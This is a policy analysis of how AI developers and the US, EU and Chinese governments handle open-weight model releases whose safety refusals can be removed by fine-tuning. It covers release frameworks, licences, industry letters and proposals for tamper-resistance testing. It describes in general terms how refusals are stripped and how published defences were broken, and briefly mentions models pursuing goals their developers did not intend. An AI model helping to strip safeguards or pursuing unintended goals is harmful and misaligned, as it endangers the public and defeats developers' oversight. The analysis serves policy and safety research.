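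Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The process has several steps:

1. Meta describes the planned release, including whether it will be open or closed, and picks comparable models to measure the new one against.
2. It tests the new model, usually in a version without safety mitigations, and assigns a risk level.
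3. It adds mitigations and checks whether they are adequate.
4. It assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the mitigations in place.
5. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approves the release, asks for more tests or requires further mitigations.

Testing without mitigations gives Meta a better idea of what the weights contain than the refusal rates it reported for Llama 3. But Meta bases its final decision on residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations, and for an open release that estimate is reliable only if the mitigations stay in place.

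If Meta finds that a model without mitigations would substantially help someone carry out a biological attack, its framework permits release once Meta has "defined, implemented, and validated" its safeguards. For a hosted model, Meta could validate a filter by trying to get past it. For an open-weight model, the same standard would have to include trying to remove the safeguard by fine-tuning. Otherwise, Meta could approve the release because of a safeguard that someone could remove in an afternoon.

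Meta says it will estimate the upper limit of a model's risk by testing it with "maximum elicitation". It explains this in terms of tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and carry out long tasks, without mentioning further training. Elsewhere it promises to consider how a model's capabilities might grow, given how it will be released. For an open release, that could well include fine-tuning, and Meta would have to include it to find the real upper limit.

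Meta says that it applies the same standards to open models, closed models and models available through a controlled API. This is reasonable if Meta accepts the same residual risk in each case, because an open model would then need longer-lasting safeguards. It would be a mistake if Meta assumes that a given safeguard reduces risk equally in each case, since only a host can repair a safeguard that breaks after release for everyone who uses the model.

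Muse Spark could show which approach Meta takes. Meta's safety and preparedness report for the model describes the evidence behind its launch as a closed model. Under the company's framework, Meta updates such a report when a change, such as a move from closed to open release, materially alters its risk assessment. If the updated report for Muse Spark only repeated the original tests, it would miss the main change, which is that users could remove the model's safeguards.

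### OpenAI, Google and Alibaba

OpenAI didn't need durable safeguards to justify releasing gpt-oss because it judged that the models fell below its threshold even without refusals. However, its study covers only that release and doesn't by itself commit OpenAI to repeating the test for its next open-weight model.

The reports on Google's open-weight Gemma models also relied on refusal rates, according to Wallace and colleagues, so they give little idea of what somebody could do with the weights.

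Alibaba filtered Qwen4-Max's training data but kept the model closed. According to a TechNode headline from 4 December, the company has since released the weights of a smaller model from the same generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B. If Alibaba trained it on the same filtered data, outsiders can now test how well the filtering withstands fine-tuning. This would also take less compute than testing the models from Moonshot and Tencent, which are many times larger.

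### What a licence can and cannot do

Developers also use licences to try to influence what happens after release. A licence can forbid certain uses, require anyone who redistributes the model to forbid them too, and state that the developer isn't liable for harm.

DeepSeek has used two very different licences, according to summaries on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and summarises them by machine. The "DeepSeek Open Source License" is described there as forbidding uses such as harming minors, discriminating against people because of personal characteristics and automating decisions about their legal rights. Anyone who redistributes the model or builds on it must impose the same limits on their own users. The summary of the "DeepSeek Model License" says that people may use, change and sell the model as they like, provided they keep the copyright notice. Under both licences,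 DeepSeek disclaims responsibility for harm.

If a start-up fine-tunes a model with the stricter licence and sells it to an insurance company, it has to include DeepSeek's limits in the contract. The start-up can then end the contract if the insurer uses the model to discriminate against applicants. If the start-up left the limits out, DeepSeek can take action against it. With the permissive licence, the start-up doesn't have to impose any limits, but it still can't easily blame DeepSeek when something goes wrong. Both licences pass responsibility from the developer to its users.

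The disclaimer mainly applies between the developer and the people who accept the licence. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack usually hasn't accepted the licence, so it might still try to sue the developer, and a court would have to decide whether the developer had been careless.

Enforcement is the main weakness. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the stricter licence lets DeepSeek cut off a user's access remotely. The company could do this to a customer of its hosted service, but it has no practical way to do so when the model runs on someone else's computer without connecting to DeepSeek. It could sue, or ask a hosting site to remove an altered copy, but it would first have to find the violator or the copy.

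A licence works best against businesses with a reputation, assets and customers to lose. Because of the licence, a cloud company might decline to host a model whose safeguards have been removed, making that model less convenient to use. The licence is unlikely to affect an anonymous ransomware group, so a developer shouldn't count it as a safeguard when estimating what such a group could do.

DeepSeek's policy also appears inconsistent. Its measures for open-weight releases include licence and acceptable-use terms covering all its main hazards, but the MIT licence it mostly uses doesn't restrict what people do with a model. DeepSeek could add separate terms or choose a different licence for riskier models. But if it added terms to a model already available under the MIT licence, users could reasonably object that the original licence allowed them to ignore the new terms.

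### The letter of July 2026

The American debate about open weights intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. News reports said that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. Four days later, Nvidia and 24 other companies published an open letter asking the US government to avoid premature restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Jensen Huang shared the letter in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026).

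Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed within days. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because earlier that week Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as allies on the issue. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Meta, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral.

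The signatories accept the central problem with removable safeguards, which is that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that the right response is to give defenders models as capable as those attackers use, so that defenders can find flaws and practise against realistic threats. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure.

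They also argue that openness could produce better safeguards, because many researchers can examine a model, find weaknesses and improve it. There is good evidence for part of this. Qi and colleagues could test TAR and RepNoise thoroughly because the creators of those defences had published their models. But as with any patch to released weights, the benefit goes mainly to careful users and the developers of later models.

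The letter also favours protections that address "real and demonstrated harms", which would spare harmless models from rules aimed at imaginary dangers. But an open-weight model's harms may be demonstrated most clearly after release, when nobody can withdraw the model. Tests before release could supply some of this evidence earlier. The signatories support rigorous testing in general terms, but they don't commit to a particular test or propose that a safeguard should withstand fine-tuning before a developer publishes weights.

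Signing the letter didn't require a company to adopt any rule for its own releases. Meta, for example, signed it and also had a detailed framework. The letter is good evidence of what Google, Mistral and Nvidia accept about losing control of weights, but not of how each decides when to publish them.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described it as the most prominent holdout. Some people accused the company of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to them on 27 July.

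In the statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His greatest concern was that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the government published the weights, and that a model it trained in secret could be the most dangerous of all.

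His second concern was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He did see a potentially higher risk from open weights here, since developers struggle to add guardrails to them or monitor their use, and can't withdraw them. But he thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless because the people he worried about were unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

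Amodei instead called for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy closed models on an industrial scale by training on their answers, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted the tests to apply worldwide and thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since they would harm China too.

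He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. This is a strong argument about biology, but it applies less well to software, where a defender can sometimes use the same model to find and fix a flaw within hours.

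Amodei allowed that the risk from open models might be reducible. He mentioned promising research on safer ways to train them, and wanted tests of whether a particular model was dangerous and whether mitigation worked. A developer with a durable safeguard could therefore use it to justify a release.

Open and closed models could go through the same test and still present very different risks. Suppose two developers have identical models that would be dangerous if they didn't refuse harmful requests. One developer hosts its model, and the other wants to publish the weights. If examiners test both models with refusals in place, both pass, although the second developer's safeguard may last only until someone fine-tunes the model. A fair test would hold both developers to the same level of risk but count only the safeguards that would still work in each one's form of release.

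Critics had already raised Anthropic's commercial interest in such rules. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that greater scrutiny of open models could protect large companies from competitors. His argument is a reason to examine who would design and pay for the tests, but it doesn't refute Amodei's point that nobody can withdraw released weights, which the letter's signatories also accept.

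Of the positions compared here, DeepSeek's preference for measures that outlast release comes closest to making durability a condition:

| Developer | What it assumes about control or removal | Test | Is durability a condition of release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Service-layer guardrails don't travel with weights | Commits to testing every planned open release without them | A preference at L2; possibly in effect at L3, through the safety margin |
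| Meta | An open release can change the risk assessment | Commits to risk assessments, usually on a version without mitigations | Not stated as a separate condition in its governance rules; residual risk decides |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | A skilled attacker will remove refusals | Fine-tuned the model adversarially before release | No; it judged the model acceptable without refusals |
| Google, Mistral and Nvidia, in the joint letter | Developers lose control of weights, and altered versions are hard to trace | The letter supports testing but specifies no test | The letter sets no such condition |
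| Anthropic | Guardrails are hard to apply to open weights, and nobody can withdraw them | Calls for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models | No fixed condition; test results should decide |

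## How governments treat removable safeguards in open-weight policy

Officials in the United States, the European Union and China have all acknowledged in writing that people can alter a model once its weights are public. None of the three requires all developers to prove, before publishing weights, that their safeguards survive tampering. The EU comes closest to requiring this, but only for the most capable models. The US government's testing programme excludes open-weight models.

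### The American review of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with public weights. His order's definition of such models accounted for tampering. It covered any model that was good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be, even if its developer had added safeguards.

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* after receiving 332 public comments. The agency accepted that safeguards on open models have limited value because attackers can remove them by fine-tuning and then share the altered copy. People can get past a closed model's safeguards too, but its host can respond, for example by screening what customers send. NTIA thought developers might be able to weaken a model's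 dangerous abilities before release, but found that researchers understood little about how well different safeguards worked.

For a risk to count as marginal, and so as a possible reason for regulating open weights, it had to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater for models with public weights than for similar closed models.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
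3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond the risk from those already public.

Suppose the help an attacker gets is scored in points: 15 from a search engine, 20 from a closed model that mostly refuses, 40 from the best open model already public, and 48 from a new open model with its refusals removed. The new model gives 33 points more help than the search engine, 28 more than the closed model and 8 more than the existing open model. Restricting it would prevent only those 8 points, because the attacker could still use the existing open model. Removable safeguards explain much of the gap between the new model and the closed one, but not the gap between the two open models.

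NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models didn't make it wise to publish another. It considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks and actively promoting openness, and chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. At the time, it knew of no model, open or closed, that helped people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. Restrictions would also hamper safety research, and the risk would persist if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software.

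The agency wanted the government to monitor open models by tracking how long they took to catch up with closed ones, setting thresholds for action, and deciding which models needed testing before their weights became widely available. It wanted the test results to be public where possible. But it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them.

NTIA also acknowledged a more basic weakness in the plan, which was that evidence to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. The government could then act on the next model, but not on the one already released. Testing before release was the part of the plan that could have reduced this problem, but later US policy didn't adopt it for open models.

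### From monitoring to encouragement

In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted exports of some model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule banned exports of the weights of models above a certain computing threshold to countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Open-weight models were exempt. A company therefore could not send the weights of a powerful closed model to a customer in China, but it could publish them online, where that customer could download them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

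That July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged open-source and open-weight AI, and presented the freedom to download and modify a model as an advantage for start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It also gave NTIA the new task of helping smaller businesses adopt open models.

The plan also directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. That is reasonable to check in a model that Americans use, but it doesn't show what someone could do with the model after removing its refusals.

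The plan's support for open weights didn't contradict the 2024 review, which had not ruled out such support. But NTIA wanted thresholds that could lead to restrictions if the risks grew, while the plan's passage on open models dealt with how to get more people to build and use them.

### A testing framework without open models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order required agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, who would use it to make critical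 infrastructure more secure.

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, and it rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for publishing a model. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology would fall outside the programme.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had defined covered models as closed-source and stated that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models. The White House hasn't published the framework, so these accounts come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in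 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) found the same in mid-October.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if the government misses a danger. An article on Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

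The exemption is partly defensible because the most capable models are closed, and open ones tend to reach the same abilities months later. Testing closed models therefore gives the government some warning of what people will soon be able to download, which is how NTIA had proposed to use such tests. But these tests can't show whether a particular developer's data filtering will withstand fine-tuning, or whether a particular open model has an unusual strength.

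Competition is probably a bigger reason for the exemption. TechCentral.ie reported that the exemption was likely meant to help the United States keep up with China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia develops open-weight models, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before, according to Mitchell. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Another expert warned that the exemption could help Chinese open-model companies.

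A voluntary American programme was never likely to reach Moonshot or Alibaba, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. It could reach American developers of open models, such as Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines. If officials extend it, they will have to change the test as well as the definition. Companies at the August meeting were told to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. For an open model, the government would also have to run a worst-case test.

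Early access for trusted partners would have to last much longer to be very useful. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place. If they are equally likely to finish on any given day, only about 4% would be ready after a month.

### The ban that officials considered

While one group of officials was preparing to exempt open models from testing, another was considering a ban on the Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the success of Kimi K3 had revived earlier proposals. In 2025, officials had considered these measures:

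- putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access without a licence
- letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models
- using powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

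Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four. By July 2026 some of them had left the government, and advocates of a harder line had gained influence. That month Senator Tom Cotton (2026) also wrote to the Commerce Secretary with concerns about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models.

The administration backed off, at least for now, after protests from the technology industry and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. It also held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which an interagency panel had approved in June, to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By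 mid-October it still hadn't listed Chinese open-weight developers over allegations that they had copied American models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The administration was relying instead on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchasing.

Removable safeguards were at most a small part of this dispute. The reported concerns included cybersecurity, possible back doors, stolen technology and the market position of American companies. None of the proposals would have exempted a Chinese model whose safeguards had proved hard to remove.

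A ban would also have done little about misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that downloadable weights could make one nearly impossible to enforce. Ransomware groups would ignore a ban even if banks obeyed it. Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so stopping American cloud companies from hosting the models might inconvenience some criminals, but those criminals could rent hardware in another country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The chips needed to train the models are an obvious candidate, because a government can stop a shipment of chips but can't stop people from copying a file.

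### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its preamble lists the possibility of removing a model's guardrails among the factors that affect systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers also wanted developers to notify the EU's AI Office early about such models, especially if they planned an open release, because it is harder to make a model comply once it has been released.

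The Act gives open-source models a partial exemption, which ends where systemic risk begins:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Doesn't apply | Required |

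To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text and D is the number of fragments in the training data. A model that uses 60 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. With half as much text it would fall well below. The line says nothing about whether the training text covered pathogens or how easily refusals come off. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models will fall below it, although the European Commission can also designate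 a model as a systemic risk for other reasons.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are law. Bengio and colleagues name Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. They name no Chinese developer, and Meta declined to sign.

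Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to put a model with systemic risk on the market only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a margin in case their safeguards fail. The safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, and developers must consider their release strategy when deciding how robust is enough. Suggested measures include filtering the training data and withholding the weights at first.

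Together, these promises can make durable safeguards a condition of release. If a signatory's open-weight model would pose an unacceptable risk without its refusals, the signatory can't rely on refusals that a few dollars of fine-tuning would remove. It has to find a safeguard that lasts, reduce the model's dangerous abilities, or keep the weights private. If the model is acceptable without its refusals, as OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be, the developer doesn't need a durable safeguard.

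This rule is sensible because it requires durability only where safety depends on it. Its weakness is that it lets developers decide which risks are acceptable and how much robustness is enough. The AI Office can question their reasoning, but the Code sets no attack budget, so companies that test against very different attackers could all call their safeguards robust enough.

The person who removes a safeguard usually has no duties as a developer. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion active parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly 200,000 times less than the threshold. The guideline protects small companies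 that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and criminals wouldn't comply with a provider's duties anyway. But it leaves the original developer as the only party that EU rules on general-purpose models can hold responsible for planning against tampering that takes so little compute.

The duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026, four months ago, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

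The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order would not affect copies that people have already downloaded, so the Commission has the most influence before release, through the threat of a fine.

### China's support for openness and control

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open-sourced model can spread to the products people build on it, and that criminals may find it easier to train a malicious version. It is guidance for companies and regulators, and doesn't require developers to show that a safeguard will survive fine-tuning.

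Chinese leaders have nevertheless supported open releases. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, openness and sharing. In the same speech, he called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that many observers overemphasized Xi's support for openness. The government wants both development and security, and Webster thinks it hasn't decided how to balance them for open-weight models.

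Webster points out that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights whenever it wanted. He infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases. Open models bring Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and may win customers for Chinese cloud companies. They attract investors and staff to start-ups, and they let others supply the computing power to run them, which helps companies that don't have enough chips to serve users and train new models at the same time.

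Chinese officials may worry less than outsiders expect about dissidents using open models. To reach many people in China, a dissident would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Developers also train political limits into the weights, but fine-tuning could weaken these like any other built-in safeguard, so the platform controls protect the government more dependably. Those controls don't protect a hospital in another country from attackers who can download the same weights and are outside Chinese surveillance.

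Webster considers it entirely possible that cyber threats to China itself will change the government's mind. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as the risks of open models approach those of Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide they are too dangerous to release, especially openly.

Draft export controls from October 2026 would restrict some AI tools for finding software flaws. The effect of such controls on open-weight models depends on whether officials treat posting weights on a public website as an export, and whether they assess a model with its refusals in place or removed. Only assessing it with refusals removed would give developers a reason to leave offensive cyber material out of training.

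Chinese officials can also restrict a release without a published rule, by talking to the company. The lack of a written requirement for durable safeguards is therefore weaker evidence about actual practice in China than it would be in the EU. This informal control also makes it hard for foreign governments to tell which releases Beijing would stop.

### The international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists China and the EU among them, but not the United States. In the report, Bengio and colleagues ask whether open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive exemptions, such as from reporting to regulators. They don't recommend particular policies. The EU has adopted some requirements and some exemptions,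 while the American framework, as reported, contains only an exemption.

The report generally avoids recommendations, but it advises open-weight developers to evaluate a model's risks before releasing it. It says they should use the same methods as closed developers, along with further tests that account for people fine-tuning the model and removing its protections. It does not say what a developer should do if a safeguard fails those tests.

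Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up over many releases, and that it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open model to cause harm. The EU's one-third guideline partly settles the question of accountability, at least for a developer's regulatory duties. Nobody has a comparable solution for accumulating risk, because each country's regulators see only the releases they cover, while attackers can use models from anywhere.

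### Why the same premise leads to different policies

Whether safeguards can be removed matters only if a model is dangerous without them. In 2024, NTIA accepted that people would remove safeguards from open models but opposed restrictions because it had little evidence that the resulting models added much risk. That reasoning was sound at the time but is much weaker now that downloadable models can attack simulated company networks. NTIA had also wanted the government to revisit its conclusion as evidence came in. The Trump administration has tested several Chinese models, but its published policy doesn't specify what results would change its support for open weights.

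Governments also disagree about how much they would lose by restricting open-weight models. An essay in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably couldn't slow China and would push users worldwide towards Chinese models. The Chinese government can make the same argument against restricting Chinese models. The EU produces fewer leading open models, so its rules fall largely on foreign companies, and it probably loses less by being strict.

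A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can lock countries into publishing. Two countries can each publish a model with weak safeguards. Publishing brings a country 5 units of benefit. Once either model is public, attackers everywhere can use it, and each country suffers 8 units of harm. A second, equally capable model adds no further harm. The results for one country are:

| | The other country withholds | The other country publishes |
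|---|---|---|
| It publishes | −3 | −3 |
| It withholds | 0 | −8 |

A country does better to withhold a model if the other country withholds too, but if the other publishes, the harm will happen anyway and publishing at least brings some benefit. Both countries would be better off if neither published, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. The United States and China are close to a situation in which both publish, and each can cite the other's releases as a reason to continue. A country whose model is well ahead of the other's can't use this excuse.

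Legal traditions also matter. EU product law routinely imposes duties on manufacturers before they sell a product, and the AI Act extends this approach to models. American officials have to consider whether publishing weights is protected speech, and the 2026 order disclaims any power to require a licence. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with compulsory safety duties, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

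This doesn't explain why a government would decline to test open models at all. In the example, a country that withholds its model alone loses 8 units, but one that tests its model and then publishes it loses only the cost of the test and perhaps a few weeks. It also learns whether its model is no more dangerous than the one already public. Compulsory testing is therefore much easier to defend than a compulsory safeguard when other countries won't cooperate. The EU requires such testing for open models with systemic risk, while the American framework doesn't offer even voluntary testing to developers who plan to publish their weights.

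## Proposals to require proven tamper resistance before release

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants developers to keep a model's weights private unless they can show that publishing them is safe. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues write that if developers can't release a model safely, it "must not be released at all". They would allow an open release only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They don't name tamper resistance as a separate condition, but if a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, that evidence has to show that the safeguards withstand tampering.

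Proposals in the US Congress are less specific about safeguards. In September 2026, senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted a power to stop unsafe releases (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December there were three other serious bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). For open-weight models, the effect of any such power depends on whether the regulator tests a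 model with its refusals in place or removed.

### How strict the requirement would be

A strict requirement to prove tamper resistance before release would cover every open-weight model. A university releasing a small translation model would have to prove that its safeguards withstand tampering, even though the model can't do anything dangerous enough to need them. Enough fine-tuning removes any safeguard, so no developer could meet the requirement unless the rule set a limit on the attacker's resources.

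Requiring proven tamper resistance only above a capability threshold would limit the requirement to models that are dangerous without their safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice can work this way for its signatories, and DeepSeek's safety margin might have the same effect on its most capable models.

Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer must take the precautions that a sensible developer would take with the knowledge available at the time. A court may not judge those precautions until years after release, and a developer that relied on weak refusals could argue that nothing better existed. This standard is reasonable for products that the maker can recall, but it suits model weights less well because they can't be recalled once released. The prospect of a lawsuit could still make a developer more careful before release.

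### Openness in proportion to evidence

Özcan and colleagues call their proposal a tiered approach. They describe several levels of access, which become more restrictive as the risk rises:

| Access | Who can get the weights | Where it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Most models, if a credible assessment finds the risk low |
| Verified access | Credentialed researchers who meet security standards | Models above a risk threshold that offer clear scientific benefits |
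| Sandbox | Nobody outside; researchers use the model in a controlled environment | Research that doesn't need the weights themselves |
| No release | Nobody | Models that no form of open release would make safe |

They leave the thresholds and test methods to government institutes, and don't number the tiers or list the evidence each one requires. They point to the UK AI Security Institute's work on safety cases, which set out precise claims, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two. For a filtered model, the claim might be that a group with $50,000 couldn't restore the missing knowledge. The evidence would be independent testers' failed attempts to restore it, and the argument would have to explain why such a group couldn't do much better.

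Özcan and colleagues' best argument for a common standard is a comparison from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction and added protections. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated in the same month, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it with few restrictions. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but without a shared test nobody outside the companies could tell. In a later opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without presenting comparable evaluations.

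The weaker part of the proposal is the optimism about technical safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* lists TAR among the promising methods, although Qi and colleagues had already shown it was unreliable. If such methods don't improve, more and more models will end up at the bottom of the table. Özcan and colleagues accept this, writing that capability gains may push some models beyond any safe form of openness and leave most of the world without access to them.

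### SB 1047 and altered copies

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a related condition on release. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million.

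The bill extended the original developer's duties to altered copies. A covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations counted as a derivative of the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so in practice the original developer would have had to plan for almost every copy with its safeguards removed.

Open-weight developers, including Meta, objected that they would be held responsible for what other people did with copies they could not see or control. An early draft also required developers to be able to shut a model down, which they cannot do once the weights are on someone else's computer. Lawmakers later limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control.

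The objection about strangers is strong if the stranger spent heavily to teach the model something new and dangerous. It is much weaker if the stranger only removed the model's refusals, because any developer can foresee that somebody will do so. The bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, but developers had to guess how much tampering a court would expect them to have planned for.

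Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a good reason to base a rule on a model's capabilities rather than its training cost.

California's next law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to disclose how they manage risks. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that safety proposals too often assume that one company controls a product's distribution and what happens downstream. In more recent debates in California, open-source developers pointed out where proposals made this assumption and won changes that, in his view, preserved the safety goals.

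### What a usable rule must specify

A rule must specify when it applies. Anthropic has sent lawmakers a draft law that would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). These thresholds describe the harm to be prevented, but casualties can't be measured in a laboratory test, so a regulator would have to choose a measurable substitute.

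One option is a trial that compares people who have a model with people who don't. Zhang describes one from March 2026, in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search. A rule for open weights would instead need a comparison group that already had the best downloadable models.

The rule must also describe the attacker. Zhang's taxonomy, posted online in August 2026, divides each of its six attributes into tiers, most of them based on research into terrorism, weapons programmes and cybercrime:

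| Attribute | Lowest tier | Intermediate | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Uses a model through existing apps | Builds tools and workflows around a model | Discovers methods new to the field |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Some specific expertise; can plan an approach | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | Up to four people who do everything | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | An institution with 100 or more members |
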